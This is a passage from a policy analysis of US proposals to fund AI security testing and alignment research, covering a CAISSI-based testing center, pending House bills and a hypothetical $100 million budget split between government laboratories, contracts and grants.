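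The proposed remit is a bigger problem than the delay. The laboratory would both look for security risks in AI models and support American AI exports. If it found a serious flaw in an American model, publishing the finding could hurt the exports the department was trying to promote. Congress or the department could avoid this conflict by giving the export work to someone else.

The laboratory would also need a competent supervisor. The memo gives that job to an expanded CAISSI, which is sensible in principle, but the present center is short of money and had no permanent leader in November. It would make more sense to strengthen the center before setting up the laboratory, or at least at the same time.

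The memo on a national center, also from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes expanding CAISSI itself into a much larger center with 80 to 150 technical staff. The center would test models, warn the president about emergencies and do its own alignment research. GAO would review it after three years.

The memo's strongest argument is that some tests require a copy of the model's parameters, and the government has nowhere safe enough to keep them. Anyone who stole the parameters would have the model, so the memo recommends a small computing site that is cut off from outside networks and able to resist foreign intelligence services. Less sensitive work would go to the Energy Department's machines. The secure site would take so long to build that starting in a crisis would be too late. The memo's goal was full capacity by early 2027, but the center's November budget was far too small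 for that.

But companies would not have to put their models in the new building. Transformer argues more broadly that even with as much money as its British counterpart, the center might lack the authority to do its job, because nobody in the government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to it. The memo suggests studying whether existing law could require access. That study should come before the construction contract, since a secure building has little value if companies don't put their models in it.

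The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the testing center a basis in law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and the House science committee approved it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The committee text (House Science Committee, 2026) requires the government to establish the center within 60 days of the bill becoming law. The center would be renamed again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

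The bill authorizes $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, Roll Call reports. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed. Transformer attributes the low figure partly to a rule that kept the bill from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

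The bill's main attraction is that it would make the center more stable. It also orders a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority. The main objection is that the bill would do little about access or influence in the meantime. Committee approval is also an early step. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

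Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to fund the center through a separate appropriation, because an authorization only permits spending. The administration had asked for more than the bill would authorize. Its request would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027 and cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by about 14% (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The center would therefore grow while NIST, whose scientists it sometimes needs, shrank.

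(Transformer puts the center's present funding higher, at about $15 million, because it adds half of a $10 million federal technology loan that covers two years.)

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of their Great American AI Act on June 4, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center for three years, MeriTalk reports. It would also move the center out of NIST and have it license private auditors, whom the largest developers would have to hire. The draft goes further than the other proposals toward solving the access problem, but these developers would not have to follow the auditors' advice.

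The draft would also override many state AI laws, which lost it the support of most Democrats. In July its sponsors introduced the audit requirements as a separate bill (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Separating the two subjects seems wise, because a member of Congress can support independent audits and still want California to keep its own laws.

**Larger grant programs.** More grants would support theory and ideas that officials had not thought of, and they could start through existing agencies. They would also keep some of the research outside both the government and the companies. But the agencies may soon have less to give. A House bill would cut NSF's budget by 20% in fiscal year 2027, and the president had asked for a 54% cut, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). Kratsios told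 Congress in July that federal research funding would fall overall that year, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). A new alignment program might therefore take its money from the mathematicians and computer scientists it is meant to attract.

A shortage of mentors may limit alignment research as well as a shortage of money. Boyd Kane argues in a post that AI safety fellowships turn away more than 95% of qualified applicants because there are too few mentors. If so, doubling the grants would not double the research, and some of the money would have to pay experienced people to train others.

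Of these proposals, the Obernolte bill is the cheapest and the easiest to defend. It should come with at least the $28 million the administration requested. A bigger laboratory would be worth considering once the center has a leader, enough staff to supervise the laboratory, and dependable access to models.

### Dividing $100 million

To illustrate the trade-offs, the tables below use a hypothetical budget in which Congress provides $100 million a year for all five kinds of work, the amount in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment. Every figure in the tables is an assumption, in millions of dollars.

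| Kind of work | Government laboratories | Research contracts | Open grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models | 22 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| Testing that needs classified knowledge | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Shared test tools and standards | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| Applied research | 5 | 16 | 9 | 30 |
| Theory | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **45** | **30** | **25** | **100** |

The government laboratories' $45 million consists of $13 million for classified testing at contractor-operated sites and $32 million for an in-house center, slightly more than the administration's request. If the center spent $10 million on computing and $400,000 on each technical employee, including overhead, it could employ 55, about half as many as Britain's AISI. The classified testing budget would pay for 26 specialists at $500,000 each.

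The contract money would buy 20 contracts of $1.5 million, the first-round cap at AI Forge. The grant money would fund about 41 grants of $600,000, roughly the average at the Alignment Project.

This budget cannot pay for everything in the proposals. A secure computing site like the one described above would use up the whole $100 million for one and a half to nearly three years, so the center would have to borrow machines from the Energy Department. The center also could not train a frontier model from scratch, which can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars according to the memo on the National AI Laboratory, so applied researchers would have to work with models that others had built.

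The applied row is the most debatable, because companies already pay for this kind of research. If the $30 million mostly helps them improve products they were going to improve anyway, half of it would do more good if spent on testing or theory.

Three changes in circumstances would move the split.

| Case | Government laboratories | Research contracts | Open grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 45 | 30 | 25 |
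| More of the work is classified | 55 | 20 | 25 |
| Companies withdraw access | 32 | 36 | 32 |
| Theory proves the bottleneck | 36 | 14 | 50 |

If the government classified most tests of cyber and biological abilities, classified testing might need $30 million instead of $13 million. The extra $17 million would come from the budgets for open testing, test tools and applied contracts. Grant funding would stay the same, because theoretical work rarely requires classified information and grant holders would be some of the few people still free to publish. There might be too few specialists with clearances to use all of the extra money, in which case the funder should leave some of it where it was.

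If companies stopped giving the government access to unreleased models, the budget for testing those models could fall from $27 million to $10 million. That would keep a core team to test models on the day of release and to resume pre-release testing if access returned. The other $17 million would go to applied research on downloadable models, tests that need only public access, and theory. This work would not replace pre-release testing, because research on an older model can't show what a company's next one will do. A law requiring access would reverse the shift, and the in-house team would then need more than its original share.

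If applied researchers kept producing safeguards that worked on one generation of models and failed on the next, that would suggest the field lacked some basic understanding and would justify raising theory funding from $15 million to $40 million. Most of the increase would come out of the budget for applied contracts. At $600,000 each, the extra $25 million would pay for about 41 more grants a year, and there may not be enough good theorists to use them. The funder should therefore phase in the increase over several years and recruit from mathematics, economics and cryptography before announcing the larger budget.

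Under these assumptions, government laboratories get at least $32 million in every case, contracts at least $14 million and grants at least $25 million. Those minimums add up to $71 million. A government unsure which case it faces could commit that much for several years, which would let laboratories hire permanent staff and let theorists plan long projects. It could then decide each year how to divide the remaining $29 million, using contracts of a year or less so that it could reallocate the money later.
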